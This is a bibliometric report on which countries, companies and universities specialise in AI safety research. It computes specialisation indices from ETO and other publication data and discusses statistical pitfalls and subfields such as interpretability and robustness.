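The number of cells that look unusual by chance depends on the size of the counts. Where the world's rate predicts 1.5 papers, zero papers is too common to be surprising, and only five or more would pass an exact test as unusually many, which happens by chance 1.9% of the time. If all 250 cells were this small, chance would produce four or five unusual ones, and all of them would look like specialisations. Papers that come in groups raise this number.

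A strict remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.02%. To count as specialised, a country would then need 32 papers where 15 were expected (an index of 2.1), or 9 where 1.5 were expected (an index of 6), so the rule would miss most real specialisation among small producers. Another approach is to accept a known proportion of errors. If 30 of the 250 cells pass the ordinary test and chance alone would produce about 12, about 40% of those 30 may be false positives. That error rate is too high for a published ranking but may be acceptable to a funder who will read the papers before spending money.

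Finer subfields increase uncertainty because they add comparisons and widen each interval. Schubert and Grupp worked out a simplified case in which going from two equal classes to five doubles the standard error.

Replacing the plain "above one" rule with a statistical test can change conclusions drawn from the index. *Inferring comparative advantage via entropy maximization* (2023) applied both to the same export data. Country rankings stayed fairly stable, but rankings of products by the kinds of economies that specialise in them had a correlation of only 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order.

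### Pooling years in a growing field

In a fast-growing field, figures pooled over several years mostly reflect the latest ones. If a country's expected number of safety papers doubles each year, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, and it publishes 4, 8, 16 and 8, its index is 2 for three years and 0.5 in the fourth. The last year accounts for more than half of the expected papers, so the pooled index is 1.2, far from its value in any single year.

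Pooling years can also produce an apparent leaning where none exists. In the next example, safety's share of the world's AI papers rises from 1% to 5%, and both countries' shares equal the world's in each year.

| | AI papers, year 1 | Safety papers, year 1 | AI papers, year 2 | Safety papers, year 2 | Pooled index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early starter | 500 | 5 | 500 | 25 | 0.82 |
| Latecomer | 100 | 1 | 900 | 45 | 1.25 |
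| World | 10,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The latecomer appears to specialise in safety only because it wrote most of its AI papers when safety was popular everywhere. This matters in practice because safety's share of papers at the conferences that Silva screened more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Calculating the expected number of safety papers separately for each year and adding up the results corrects the problem. The early starter then has 30 safety papers against 30 expected and the latecomer has 46 against 46, so both score 1.

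Delays in the data, such as the possible gaps in ETO's latest two years, are a problem because they affect the years with the most weight. If the database is missing 15 of the latecomer's 45 safety papers from year 2 but none of its other papers, the latecomer's index falls to 0.69, even with expected numbers calculated year by year. Analysts can check for this by leaving out the latest two years, but in a field that grows this fast they would lose much of the evidence.

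A single new group can move a small country's index from below 1 to above 1. The country in the earlier example has an index of 1.47, but one laboratory wrote 12 of its 22 safety papers. Without that laboratory, the country would have 10 safety papers out of 488 AI papers and an index of 0.68. The increase is real, but it reflects one appointment or grant and could disappear if the head of the laboratory moves abroad.

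Many apparent changes in a country's index are only chance variation. If a country had 22 safety papers one year and 14 the next, with 15 expected both times, its index would fall from 1.47 to 0.93. A difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. Schubert and Grupp provide a test for changes over time, which analysts should run before explaining such a reversal.

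### How stable such indices have been

The closest precedent for AI safety is deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. *Deep learning, deep change?* calculated the index for countries and regions from arXiv papers up to 2017, using only papers with more citations than the median for their year. Deep learning's share of the papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards. Oxfordshire's index rose more than sevenfold, while the index fell for most European countries in the comparison. China had the highest index after 2012 and had already specialised in deep learning before then.

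The study found that indices varied widely in the early years and then converged, which it interprets as a new technology settling down. Part of this convergence must be statistical. If a country's expected number of papers grows from 3 to 15, the scatter in its index due to chance alone falls from 0.58 to 0.26. The study includes only the more active places, which reduces this effect but cannot remove it.

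Luck cannot explain the largest changes in output, however. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) counted about 5,000 American papers from the 1990s, more than from any other country. In the following decade, China published about 20,000 and the United States about 14,000. These are paper counts rather than specialisation indices, but a country's index can hardly stay the same when its position in a field changes that much, unless the rest of its research changes similarly.

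Countries' shares of a small field can remain unstable for decades. *Lev1*, a table from the Swedish university KTH, gives five-year counts of papers on flotation, a method of separating minerals. South Africa had 12 of 285 papers in 2000–2004 and 36 of 229 in 2005–2009, so its share almost quadrupled. If papers were independent, a jump this large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times, which suggests a real change, perhaps in only a few groups. The American share fell from 19% in 1990–1994 to 3% in 2010–2014.

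Research on citations suggests that intervals are also poor forecasts. *Confidence intervals for normalised citation counts* (2017) found that countries' later citation rates fell outside the 95% intervals calculated for earlier years more often than they should have, and increasingly so as the gap between the years grew. The intervals allowed for chance variation in a given year, but not for real changes in a country's research.

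Specialisation persists to some extent. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, regions that specialised in deep learning before 2012 tended to do so afterwards, even allowing for their size and local industry. But the statistical model explained little of the variation between regions, so for a young field like AI safety, an index from several years ago is a weak guide to where the specialists are now.

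## Which countries and institutions lean towards AI safety

American AI researchers devote about 1.5 times the world average share of their articles to safety, and Chinese AI researchers devote about half the average. Both values come from ETO's counts of AI safety articles and of all AI articles for 2019–2024. ETO does not publish a specialisation index, so these values and those below are new calculations from its data.

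The index also needs world totals, which have to be estimated from ETO's rounded percentages. The 11,829 American safety articles are 21% of the world's. The unrounded share could be as high as 21.5%, so the world total is at least 55,019. Germany's 2,588 articles are 5%, which could be as low as 4.5% unrounded, so the total is at most 57,511. The same method gives between 1.805 and 1.877 million AI articles. With best guesses of 56,000 safety articles and 1.84 million AI articles, safety makes up 3.04% of the world's AI articles, though rounding could put the true figure anywhere from 2.93% to 3.19%.

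| Country | AI safety articles | AI articles | Safety share | Index | Range due to rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.49 | 1.42–1.54 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.27 | 1.22–1.32 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 1.11 | 1.06–1.15 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.05 | 1.00–1.09 |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 2.9% | 0.94 | 0.90–0.98 |
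| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 2.5% | 0.81 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 0.53 | 0.51–0.55 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.48 | 0.46–0.50 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 0.41 | 0.39–0.43 |

Rounding moves all the values up or down together, so it cannot change their order. Chance adds only a few per cent of uncertainty. Britain could therefore be exactly average, and Canada and France are close to average. The gap between the United States and China is far too large for rounding or chance to explain. It also does not depend on the world totals, because it can be calculated directly from the two countries' figures. Safety's share of AI articles is about three times as high in the United States (4.5%) as in China (1.5%).

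Only these nine countries are among the ten largest producers in both tables, but the cut-offs limit the possible index values for two more. South Korea has 47,772 AI articles and no more safety articles than Japan, so its index is at most 0.64. Australia has 1,186 safety articles and no more AI articles than France, so its index is at least 0.96.

All the national values may be too low. Only 2.5% of the nine countries' AI articles are about safety, which gives them a combined index of 0.81. The remaining articles in ETO's world total, which come from other countries or have no known country, would have to be about 4.2% safety research. Other countries are unlikely to lean towards safety almost as strongly as the United States, especially as South Korea is the largest AI producer among them. More probably, ETO lacks the authors' countries for a larger share of safety articles than of other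 AI articles.

With the nine countries' own average as the base instead, the index is 1.8 for the United States, 1.3 for Britain, 1.2 for France, 1.0 for Italy, 0.6 for China and 0.5 for India. The order stays the same, but Britain and France now lean clearly towards safety. The United States could be even further ahead. Its share of safety articles fell so sharply when the Emerging Technology Observatory revised its affiliation data that American safety articles may be missing country information more often than others.

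### Highly cited articles

The same calculation works for ETO's counts of highly cited articles. These counts imply about 5,560 highly cited safety articles and 180,000 highly cited AI articles worldwide, roughly a tenth of all articles in each field, as the definition requires. The next table leaves out France and Japan because they are not among the ten countries with the most highly cited safety articles.

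| Country | Index, all articles | Index, highly cited articles | Share of its safety articles that are highly cited | Share of its AI articles that are highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 1.24 | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Germany | 1.27 | 1.00 | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| Canada | 1.11 | 0.95 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| United Kingdom | 1.05 | 0.72 | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Italy | 0.81 | 0.59 | 9.6% | 13.1% |
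| China | 0.48 | 0.50 | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| India | 0.41 | 0.28 | 4.3% | 6.1% |

Every index falls except China's. Britain's falls the most, and chance does not explain the drop, since 313 highly cited safety articles give an interval of about 0.64 to 0.81. Britain's index falls because 18% of British AI articles reach the top tenth of their field but only 13% of British safety articles do, as the last two columns show. Both rates are above the world's 10%.

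The average British safety article still has 37.8 citations, slightly more than the 34.2 of the average British AI article. An article probably needs more citations to reach the most-cited tenth of safety articles than the most-cited tenth of all AI articles, because safety articles averaged 28 citations and AI articles 16 in ETO's data up to 2023. Some British safety articles may therefore miss the top tenth in safety but have enough citations to be in the top tenth for AI. A fairer test would count how many of the most-cited tenth of all AI articles concern safety, but ETO does not publish that number.

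The highly cited index shows where influential work is concentrated within each field, and by that measure Britain is relatively stronger in the rest of AI than in safety. Europe showed a similar pattern in earlier data. For 2017–2022, the Emerging Technology Observatory credited European authors with 19% of safety articles and 17% of AI articles, which gives an index of 1.1. Among highly cited articles, their shares were 15% for safety and 19% for AI, which gives 0.8. The American index was also lower for highly cited articles than for all articles (1.6 against 2.2), while China's was slightly higher (0.6 against 0.5).

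Singapore leans at least slightly towards safety on this measure. It has 165 highly cited safety articles and at most 5,198 highly cited AI articles (Saudi Arabia's total), so its index is at least 1.0 and possibly much higher.

### Six years in one number

A single index for 2019–2024 does not show how quickly the countries have converged. In China, safety articles grew by 365% over that period and AI articles by 119%, so safety's share of AI research became 2.1 times as large (4.65 ÷ 2.19). In the United States, safety articles grew by 66% and AI articles by 35%, so the share became only 1.2 times as large.

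ETO's growth rates and six-year totals are enough to estimate each country's share at the start and end of the period, assuming its output grew by the same percentage every year. The last column of the next table doesn't depend on that assumption.

| Country | Estimated safety share, 2019 | Estimated safety share, 2024 | Share in 2024 ÷ share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.2 |
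| Germany | 2.9% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2.6% | 3.8% | 1.5 |
| Canada | 2.5% | 4.2% | 1.7 |
| France | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| Italy | 1.9% | 3.0% | 1.6 |
| Japan | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.0 |
| China | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1 |
| India | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.1 |

The American share was about 4.4 times China's in 2019 and about 2.6 times in 2024. By 2024 Germany had almost caught up with the United States, and India, which comes last in the pooled ranking, was level with China. India had only about 65 safety articles in 2019, so a few active groups could account for much of its early growth.

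The nine countries' combined share also rose, from about 2.0% in 2019 to 2.9% in 2024. Relative to that average, China's index rose from 0.45 to 0.67, while the American index fell from 2.0 to 1.7. American researchers devoted more of their effort to safety over that period, but their share grew proportionally less than the average.

At these rates the Chinese and American shares would meet in about 2033. That date is unreliable because it assumes that both growth rates will continue, and they come from a period when the nature of safety research changed. ETO's figures for 2023 and 2024 may also be incomplete, and the missing articles could include more safety research in one country than in another. But the convergence is too large to dismiss, since China's share would have grown no faster than America's only if ETO's 2024 count of Chinese safety articles were about 70% too high relative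 to its other counts.

The low Indian share in 2019 is also mildly reassuring about ETO's classifier, because it means the classifier wrongly labelled at most about 0.4% of Indian AI articles as safety research that year.

### Companies and universities

Institutions differ more than countries do. The next table includes every institution for which ETO gives both counts.

| Institution | Country | AI safety articles | AI articles | Safety share | Index |
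|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% | 3.0 |
| Google | United States | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% | 2.6 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% | 2.6 |
| Meta | United States | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% | 2.3 |
| Nvidia | United States | 83 | 1,614 | 5.1% | 1.7 |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% | 1.6 |
| Baidu | China | 76 | 1,809 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
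| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 14,290 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 25,877 | 1.9% | 0.6 |

The order of the companies at the top of the list is uncertain. IBM's interval runs from about 2.6 to 3.4 even if its articles are independent of one another, and it overlaps with Google's. At the bottom of the list, Alibaba's interval includes 1.

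The figures for Google probably leave out part of its research, because ETO may separately count articles from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* combines Google with its parent company, Alphabet, and ranks the group ahead of Microsoft for AI articles, whereas Google alone is slightly behind.

American universities are missing from the table because so many Chinese institutions publish more AI research. Nine of the ten largest producers of AI articles are Chinese and the other is French. The institution in tenth place has 8,471 AI articles, and no American university can have more, so a minimum index can still be calculated for each. Carnegie Mellon, with 646 safety articles, has an index of at least 2.5, in the same range as the large American companies. The minimum is about 1.7 for MIT and Stanford and 1.6 for Berkeley.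 The Technical University of Munich, the only German institution among the ten largest producers of safety articles, has an index of at least 1.3.

Companies seem to lean towards safety more than universities do, and a second dataset supports this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared articles on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It divided credit for each article among its authors' institutions, and classified 16% of the companies' articles as safety and reliability research, compared with 12% of the universities'. It defines safety research differently from ETO and calculates its percentages from a different set of articles, so only the direction of the difference is comparable. Both datasets also omit research that companies choose not to publish.

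### The laboratories that are missing

The organisations best known for AI safety do not appear in the table. An institution needs 326 safety articles to be among ETO's ten largest producers, and a company needs 76 to be among the ten largest corporate producers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built its reputation on safety research, but *Anthropic*, its profile in ETO's company tracker, lists only nine AI articles for 2014–2024, four of them on safety.

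Four out of nine articles is 44%, which gives an index of about 15. With so few articles, the 95% interval runs from roughly 4.5 to 26. A non-profit that works only on AI safety would score 33, the highest possible value, whether it had published one article or a hundred. For such organisations, the index only confirms their stated focus, and a count of their articles is more informative.

Even counting Anthropic's papers is difficult. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found none in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, and had to collect them from the company's website. It credited Anthropic with the equivalent of 62 whole papers by March 2025, after dividing joint work among its authors. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found Anthropic authors on 51 safety papers at three large conferences between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI authors on 74, and Google DeepMind authors on 107.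 Some of these papers are more recent than ETO's data, but that alone can't explain the gap between 51 and ETO's four.

Publication lists on company websites fill the gap in numbers, but they don't make the companies comparable. An index built on them would mostly reflect how each company runs its website. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* draws on 86 blog posts from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Finke warns that adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. The analysis found a falling share of safety posts at Anthropic, but a reader pointed out that it had missed many safety posts that appear only on a separate website. Another reader objected that DeepMind's share looks low because it publishes so much work in other sciences.

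Some safety organisations are missing from the data because their researchers list another employer. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation on the project's list. The project credited MATS even if the authors only thanked it in their acknowledgements. In ETO's data, a paper by a fellow who lists a university raises that university's index instead.

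### Why China scores low and Tsinghua does not

Tsinghua, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba each have an index above 1, while China as a whole has 0.48. The four have little effect on the national index because they supply at most 5% of China's AI articles and up to 14% of its safety articles. Without them, China's index would be about 0.44.

Most of China's other large producers seem to lean away from safety. Those absent from ETO's list of the ten largest safety producers can have at most 326 safety articles each, so the index is at most 0.78 for the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 0.87 for Zhejiang University and 0.91 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The nine Chinese institutions among the world's ten largest producers of AI research account for at most a quarter of China's AI articles. Hundreds of smaller universities, institutes and companies produce the rest, so they largely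 determine the national index.

The United States has the same pattern, with higher index values. Its six companies in the table have a combined index of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the country as a whole. Judging either country only by its famous institutions would therefore overestimate how much of its AI research concerns safety.

This explains how the values fit together but not why the Chinese average is so low. Language is one possible reason, because ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, and it advises against drawing definitive conclusions about China's output from its data. But the missing articles would have to concern safety unusually often to explain the gap. Suppose there are about 460,000 of them, as many as there are Chinese AI articles in the data. To bring China's index up to 1, 5.7% of them would have to concern safety, nearly four times the rate among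 China's English-language articles and more than the American rate of 4.5%. If there were twice as many, the required rate would still be 4.6%. Language could move China's index somewhat in either direction, but it is very unlikely to account for the whole shortfall.

A more serious possibility is that ETO's definition of safety lowers the count for China. Under ETO's annotation guidelines, articles that rely on better benchmark scores as evidence of their value are less likely to qualify. Work that uses AI to solve an existing safety problem, such as detecting intruders in a computer network, usually does not count. Both rules could exclude a lot of engineering research, which China produces in large quantities.

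The figures for adversarial machine learning, which includes attacks on models and defences against them, show that it matters where the boundary of safety research is drawn. ETO counts 8,984 Chinese articles on the subject, 27% of the world total, which gives China an index of about 1.1. China has fewer safety articles in total, so at least 2,200 of its adversarial articles lack the safety label, even though ETO's definition of safety includes adversarial attacks. Some of these are probably about generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other to produce realistic images and usually have nothing to do with safety.

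A broader definition of safety would narrow the gap but not close it. Adding each country's adversarial articles to its safety articles, assuming the two sets don't overlap, would raise China's index only to about 0.7. The index would come close to 1 only if nearly all the world's unlabelled adversarial articles were Chinese.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms that China leads the world in AI publications, but a large output lowers the index only if the extra articles are on subjects other than safety. ETO's counts show which subjects those are.

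| Subject | China's index | American index |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Large language models | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Autonomy | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Natural language processing | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| AI in medicine | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| AI safety | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Computer vision, the analysis of images and video, makes up 44% of China's AI articles and 24% of America's, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). This leaves a smaller share of China's articles for other subjects. China's index is also below 1 for natural language processing, the analysis of text and speech, according to ETO's counts. The values for medicine and for autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, come from shares in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Each country's value for medicine is almost the same as its value for safety, but China's low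 value for medicine doesn't mean that its researchers are indifferent to health.

Leaving computer vision out of the base for every country raises China's index for safety from 0.48 to 0.59, which closes about a fifth of its gap to 1. Other applied work must account for some of the remaining gap. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, published 1,834 AI articles, more than Baidu, Meta or Nvidia, and they averaged only 10 citations each. Much of that work presumably concerns running a power network.

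But institutions that concentrate heavily on computer vision can still do a lot of safety research. Computer vision makes up 49% of the AI articles of Baidu, Nvidia and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, yet both companies have a safety index well above 1, while the Academy's is 0.6. China's low value is also not due to a lack of research on language models, which now dominate discussions of AI risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits Chinese authors with 29% of the world's articles on these models, slightly more than their share of all AI articles.

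Differences in priorities are the hardest explanation to test, because article counts do not show why people wrote the articles. The best available check is to compare similar institutions. Safety makes up 7.5% of the AI articles from the six American companies in the table and 4.1% of those from the three Chinese companies. The American share is 1.8 times as high among these companies, compared with three times as high nationally. Comparing only companies avoids most of the effect of China's many smaller universities and applied institutes, but a substantial gap remains. Part of the gap may come from the definition of safety or from what the companies choose to publish, but a reasonable explanation for the rest is that Chinese companies give safety lower priority. If so, that priority was probably rising, at least in the country as a whole, since safety articles in China grew three times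 as fast as AI articles between 2019 and 2024.

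## Specialisation in interpretability, robustness and evaluations

Nobody appears to have published the specialisation index by country for interpretability, robustness or evaluations. The nearest evidence is a study of 150 topics across all of AI, regional counts of papers up to 2020, lists of Chinese papers on advanced models, and ETO's count of articles on adversarial machine learning. This evidence suggests that Chinese researchers lean more towards robustness than interpretability, and that European researchers were unusually active in interpretability before 2021, but it provides very little information about evaluations.

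### An index for 150 AI topics

Zhou and colleagues calculated the index for the six countries that publish the most AI research. They used a statistical model to identify topics from the words in titles and abstracts. The model can divide a paper among several topics, so a paper about fooling a face recognition system might count partly as research on attacks and partly as research on images.

| Country | Main areas of specialisation |
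|---|---|
| United States | Many topics, especially language and robotics |
| China | Computer vision, and older statistical methods such as clustering |
| United Kingdom | A few topics in language and classic algorithms |
| Japan | Robotics and manufacturing |
| Germany | Language |
| France | Mathematical topics |

Only one of the 150 topics, "adversarial attack", clearly concerns safety. Topics on measuring a model's uncertainty and, probably, on showing which parts of an image influenced its classification are borderline. The study plots its index values on network diagrams instead of listing them, and its country profiles don't mention adversarial attacks.

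Interpretability has no topic of its own, probably because the field was too small. With 150 topics, the average topic covers 0.67% of the papers, while interpretability made up about 0.26% of AI papers in CSET's count from the same period. The topics are also patterns of words, and some, such as "experimental result" and "literature review", do not match subjects a researcher would recognise.

The study's main finding concerns how countries gain new specialisations. Zhou and colleagues treat two topics as related if the same authors tend to write about both. For each topic in which a country does not yet specialise, they calculate a density:

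density = relatedness to topics in which the country specialises ÷ relatedness to all topics

Suppose adversarial attacks have a relatedness of 0.6 to object recognition, 0.3 to speech recognition and 0.1 to machine translation, and none to anything else. A country that specialises only in object recognition has a density of 0.6 for adversarial attacks, and one that specialises only in machine translation has a density of 0.1. Zhou and colleagues found that countries were much more likely to gain a specialisation in a topic within the next decade if their density for it was high.

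Part of this pattern may come from the cut-off at 1. A country's index may already be close to 1 in topics near its strengths, so a few more papers could make it count as specialised. The comparison does not adjust for the index's starting value.

Papers close to a country's existing strengths were also more likely to be among the most cited 5% of their year. Zhou and colleagues scored this closeness and found that papers scoring about 0.6 were four times as likely to reach that group as papers scoring about 0.1. The association was strong in every country except the United Kingdom. But even with closeness included, their statistical model still explained little of the difference between highly cited papers and others.

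Patents show similar continuity. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that the specialisations of China, Japan, South Korea and the United States within AI patents usually matched their specialisations across all patents. The exception was South Korea, which specialised in speech processing within AI patents before it did so across all patents.

If AI safety follows the same pattern, a country's safety researchers will tend to choose problems close to what its other AI researchers already do. China's record in robustness fits this well, because Chinese researchers specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, before research on attacks against image classifiers became common.

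### Regional counts up to 2020

The citation clusters of Toner and Acharya also show which countries and regions wrote the papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

| Area | Papers in clusters | Estimated share on the subject | Position of the main producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 92% | United States clearly ahead of China, both growing fast from 2018 to 2020 |
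| Interpretability | 5,004 | 84% | United States first, European Union a close second, China far behind |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 63% or 72% | United States first, European Union second, China third |

Reward learning has two estimates because Toner and Acharya give different figures in different tables for two of its three clusters. Both estimates are less reliable than the counts for the other two areas, because Toner and Acharya found that much of the reward learning work had other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. China's rise to third place in reward learning between 2015 and 2019 may therefore reflect growth in robotics more than interest in safety.

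These are counts of papers, but they still contain some information about specialisation. Comparing two subfields within one country cancels out its share of the world's AI papers:

index for interpretability ÷ index for robustness = share of the world's interpretability papers ÷ share of the world's robustness papers

If a country wrote 20% of the world's robustness papers and 10% of its interpretability papers, its index for interpretability would be half its index for robustness, however much AI research it did overall. China trailed the United States by much more in interpretability than in robustness, so its index was almost certainly lower in interpretability. By the same reasoning, the European Union specialised more in interpretability, where it came close to the United States, than in robustness, where its output did not stand out and grew at almost the same rate as that of the "rest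 of world" group.

Toner and Acharya also searched with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters. This makes it less likely that they overlooked a large Chinese-language literature on interpretability. But they describe the check as informal, and it could not detect Chinese papers scattered among clusters on other subjects.

China's leaning towards robustness also appears in newer data. In ETO's counts for 2019–2024, China's index is more than twice as high for adversarial machine learning as for AI safety (1.1 against 0.5), while the American index is slightly lower. Articles on generative adversarial networks may inflate the Chinese figure, but they would explain the whole gap only if they made up more than half of China's articles on adversarial machine learning and none of the other countries'.

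Both datasets mainly measure adversarial research rather than robustness as a whole. The cluster on adversarial examples supplied 72% of CSET's robustness papers, and ETO's category covers attacks and defences by definition. A country could score high on both while doing little research on accidental failures, such as a medical program that works in one hospital but fails in another. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had led researchers to neglect related problems.

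Expertise in computer vision is the most obvious explanation for China's position in robustness, but it cannot be the only one. The paper that introduced adversarial examples was a natural starting point for vision researchers, since it showed altered photographs of a school bus and a white dog that a classifier labelled as ostriches. But the most cited paper in CSET's interpretability clusters, by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014, also studied image classifiers, and Chinese researchers took up that line of work much less. One possible reason is that researchers can score attacks and defences by the share of attacks that succeed, while interpretability has no comparably simple measure. That would favour robustness wherever researchers compete mainly on benchmarks.

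### Did European law encourage interpretability research?

Toner and Acharya suggest that the European Union's strength in interpretability may be partly due to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 privacy law with provisions on a person's right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed their data. Lawyers dispute whether and how these provisions apply to machine learning, but the prospect of a legal duty to explain a model's decisions could have been enough to attract researchers and funders to the field.

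The timing fits, since interpretability research grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. But it also grew rapidly in the United States, which produced more of it than Europe. The law applied to American companies with European customers too, so it could have encouraged research in both places. That would explain some of the worldwide growth but less of Europe's relative strength.

The European Union also came second in reward learning, where a right to explanation has no obvious relevance. ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* lists the leading countries in 18 research clusters on subjects including privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability. The United States and China lead overall, but at least one European country, counting the United Kingdom, is among the top three in 13 of them. Europe's position in interpretability may therefore be part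 of a wider interest in trustworthy AI, which could have encouraged both the research and the law.

Some of the research also belongs to an older tradition of extracting decision rules from neural networks. A cluster on this topic supplied 1,483 papers, or 30% of the interpretability count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces related work to the early 1990s, when researchers extracted simple step-by-step machines from networks that processed sequences. If Europeans were already prominent in this tradition, the law cannot explain that part of their output.

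The hypothesis could be tested by comparing the European Union's share of interpretability papers before and after 2016 with its shares of robustness and reward-learning papers in the same years. An increase only in interpretability would support it. The United Kingdom, which was still in the European Union when the law was passed, would need a separate count because Toner and Acharya group it with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It would also help to separate methods that explain single decisions, such as why a program refused a loan, from research on how models work in general, because the law gives companies a much stronger reason to fund the former.

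### How interpretability has changed

The European Union's second place is based on old data, and the field's focus has since changed. The research that CSET counted mostly explained the output of image classifiers and other fairly small networks. Much of the newer work is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal steps by which a model produces its behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in a programme that began in 2020 described image networks as "circuits" of understandable parts, and later researchers applied the idea to language models. By mid-2024 they were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break up a model's tangled internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

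This shift affects which older papers seem relevant. Toner and Acharya left out a cluster of 548 papers on language processing because they judged only 16% of them relevant to interpretability, an estimate they called especially tentative. Some of those papers studied how networks represent language. Barez and colleagues include similar research in the history of mechanistic interpretability, such as tests of whether a word's grammatical category can be read from a model's internal activity. Counting more of this research as interpretability would probably favour countries that specialise in language research, which include the United States and Germany in Zhou and colleagues' data.

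The new work is also harder to count. Several important works first appeared on websites, and Barez and colleagues colour their citations to distinguish formally published work from work without peer review. Joint papers also affect the figures for a small subfield. Their survey, for example, has more than two dozen authors at institutions in at least seven countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates), and full counting credits each country with one interpretability paper. This hardly changes the index for the United States, but it could noticeably raise the index of a country expected to have only one or two such papers.

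A country's index for interpretability can also change because researchers elsewhere move to other areas of safety. Silva found that interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The number of interpretability papers still rose from about 20 to about 420, because safety research as a whole grew so quickly. If a country's safety researchers devoted 55.9% of their papers to interpretability in both years, the country's index would rise from 1 to 1.7 with AI safety as the comparison base.

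The same country could score very differently with all AI papers as the base. Interpretability rose from about 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers at these conferences. If a country had kept interpretability at 0.3% of its AI research, its index would have fallen from 1 to about 0.13. Silva's definition leaves out explanations of small or specialised models, so the rise would probably be smaller in a count that included this older work.

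### Chinese research on advanced models

The most detailed counts of Chinese safety research come from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers and preprints from between April 2023 and May 2024 that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It includes only research on large general-purpose models and on AI models for science. The monthly average rose from 6 papers in the first seven months to nearly 15 in the last six.

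Alignment, which Concordia AI defines to include controlling what systems are inclined to do, was the most common subject. Robustness research was also strong, and included work on hidden triggers that make shopping agents misbehave and image attacks on models that process both pictures and text. Interpretability made up a much smaller share than the other main subjects. Concordia AI attributes this partly to the dataset's exclusion of smaller models, which interpretability researchers often study.

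That exclusion cannot explain the same weakness in CSET's earlier counts, which include small models, so the two sources together are better evidence than either alone. But Concordia AI compares the subjects only within China, and interpretability may be just as rare elsewhere. Calculating an index would require sorting papers from the rest of the world by the same rules.

Concordia AI's 2026 report, released on July 14 according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, suggests rapid growth. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes the report's count of 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. If papers appeared independently of one another, chance alone would produce a gap this large between two months about 4% of the time. Monthly counts probably vary more than that, because researchers often finish papers just before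 conference deadlines. But the increase from nearly 15 a month in 2023–2024 is too large for such variation to explain.

The number of key research groups rose from 11 in the 2024 report to 28 in the 2026 report, according to EconoTimes, and 20 of the 28 were at universities. This increase is weaker evidence that the number of specialists grew. For the 2024 report, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers in the dataset. With a fixed threshold like this, the count rises when existing groups publish more. When Concordia AI raised the threshold for the 2024 report, the count fell from 13 to 11 even though more Chinese groups were taking an interest in safety.

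EconoTimes also reports that Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The totals it quotes are not broken down by subfield, but a lab with that share of papers could affect the figures for any subfield. For example, if half of the lab's papers were about evaluations, and evaluations made up a tenth of the Chinese total, the lab would account for half of China's evaluation papers.

Chinese groups are also working on mechanistic interpretability. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, lists it among the subjects of recent Chinese technical papers, along with the security of AI agents. The newsletter selects notable papers, so it is not evidence of how common this research is.

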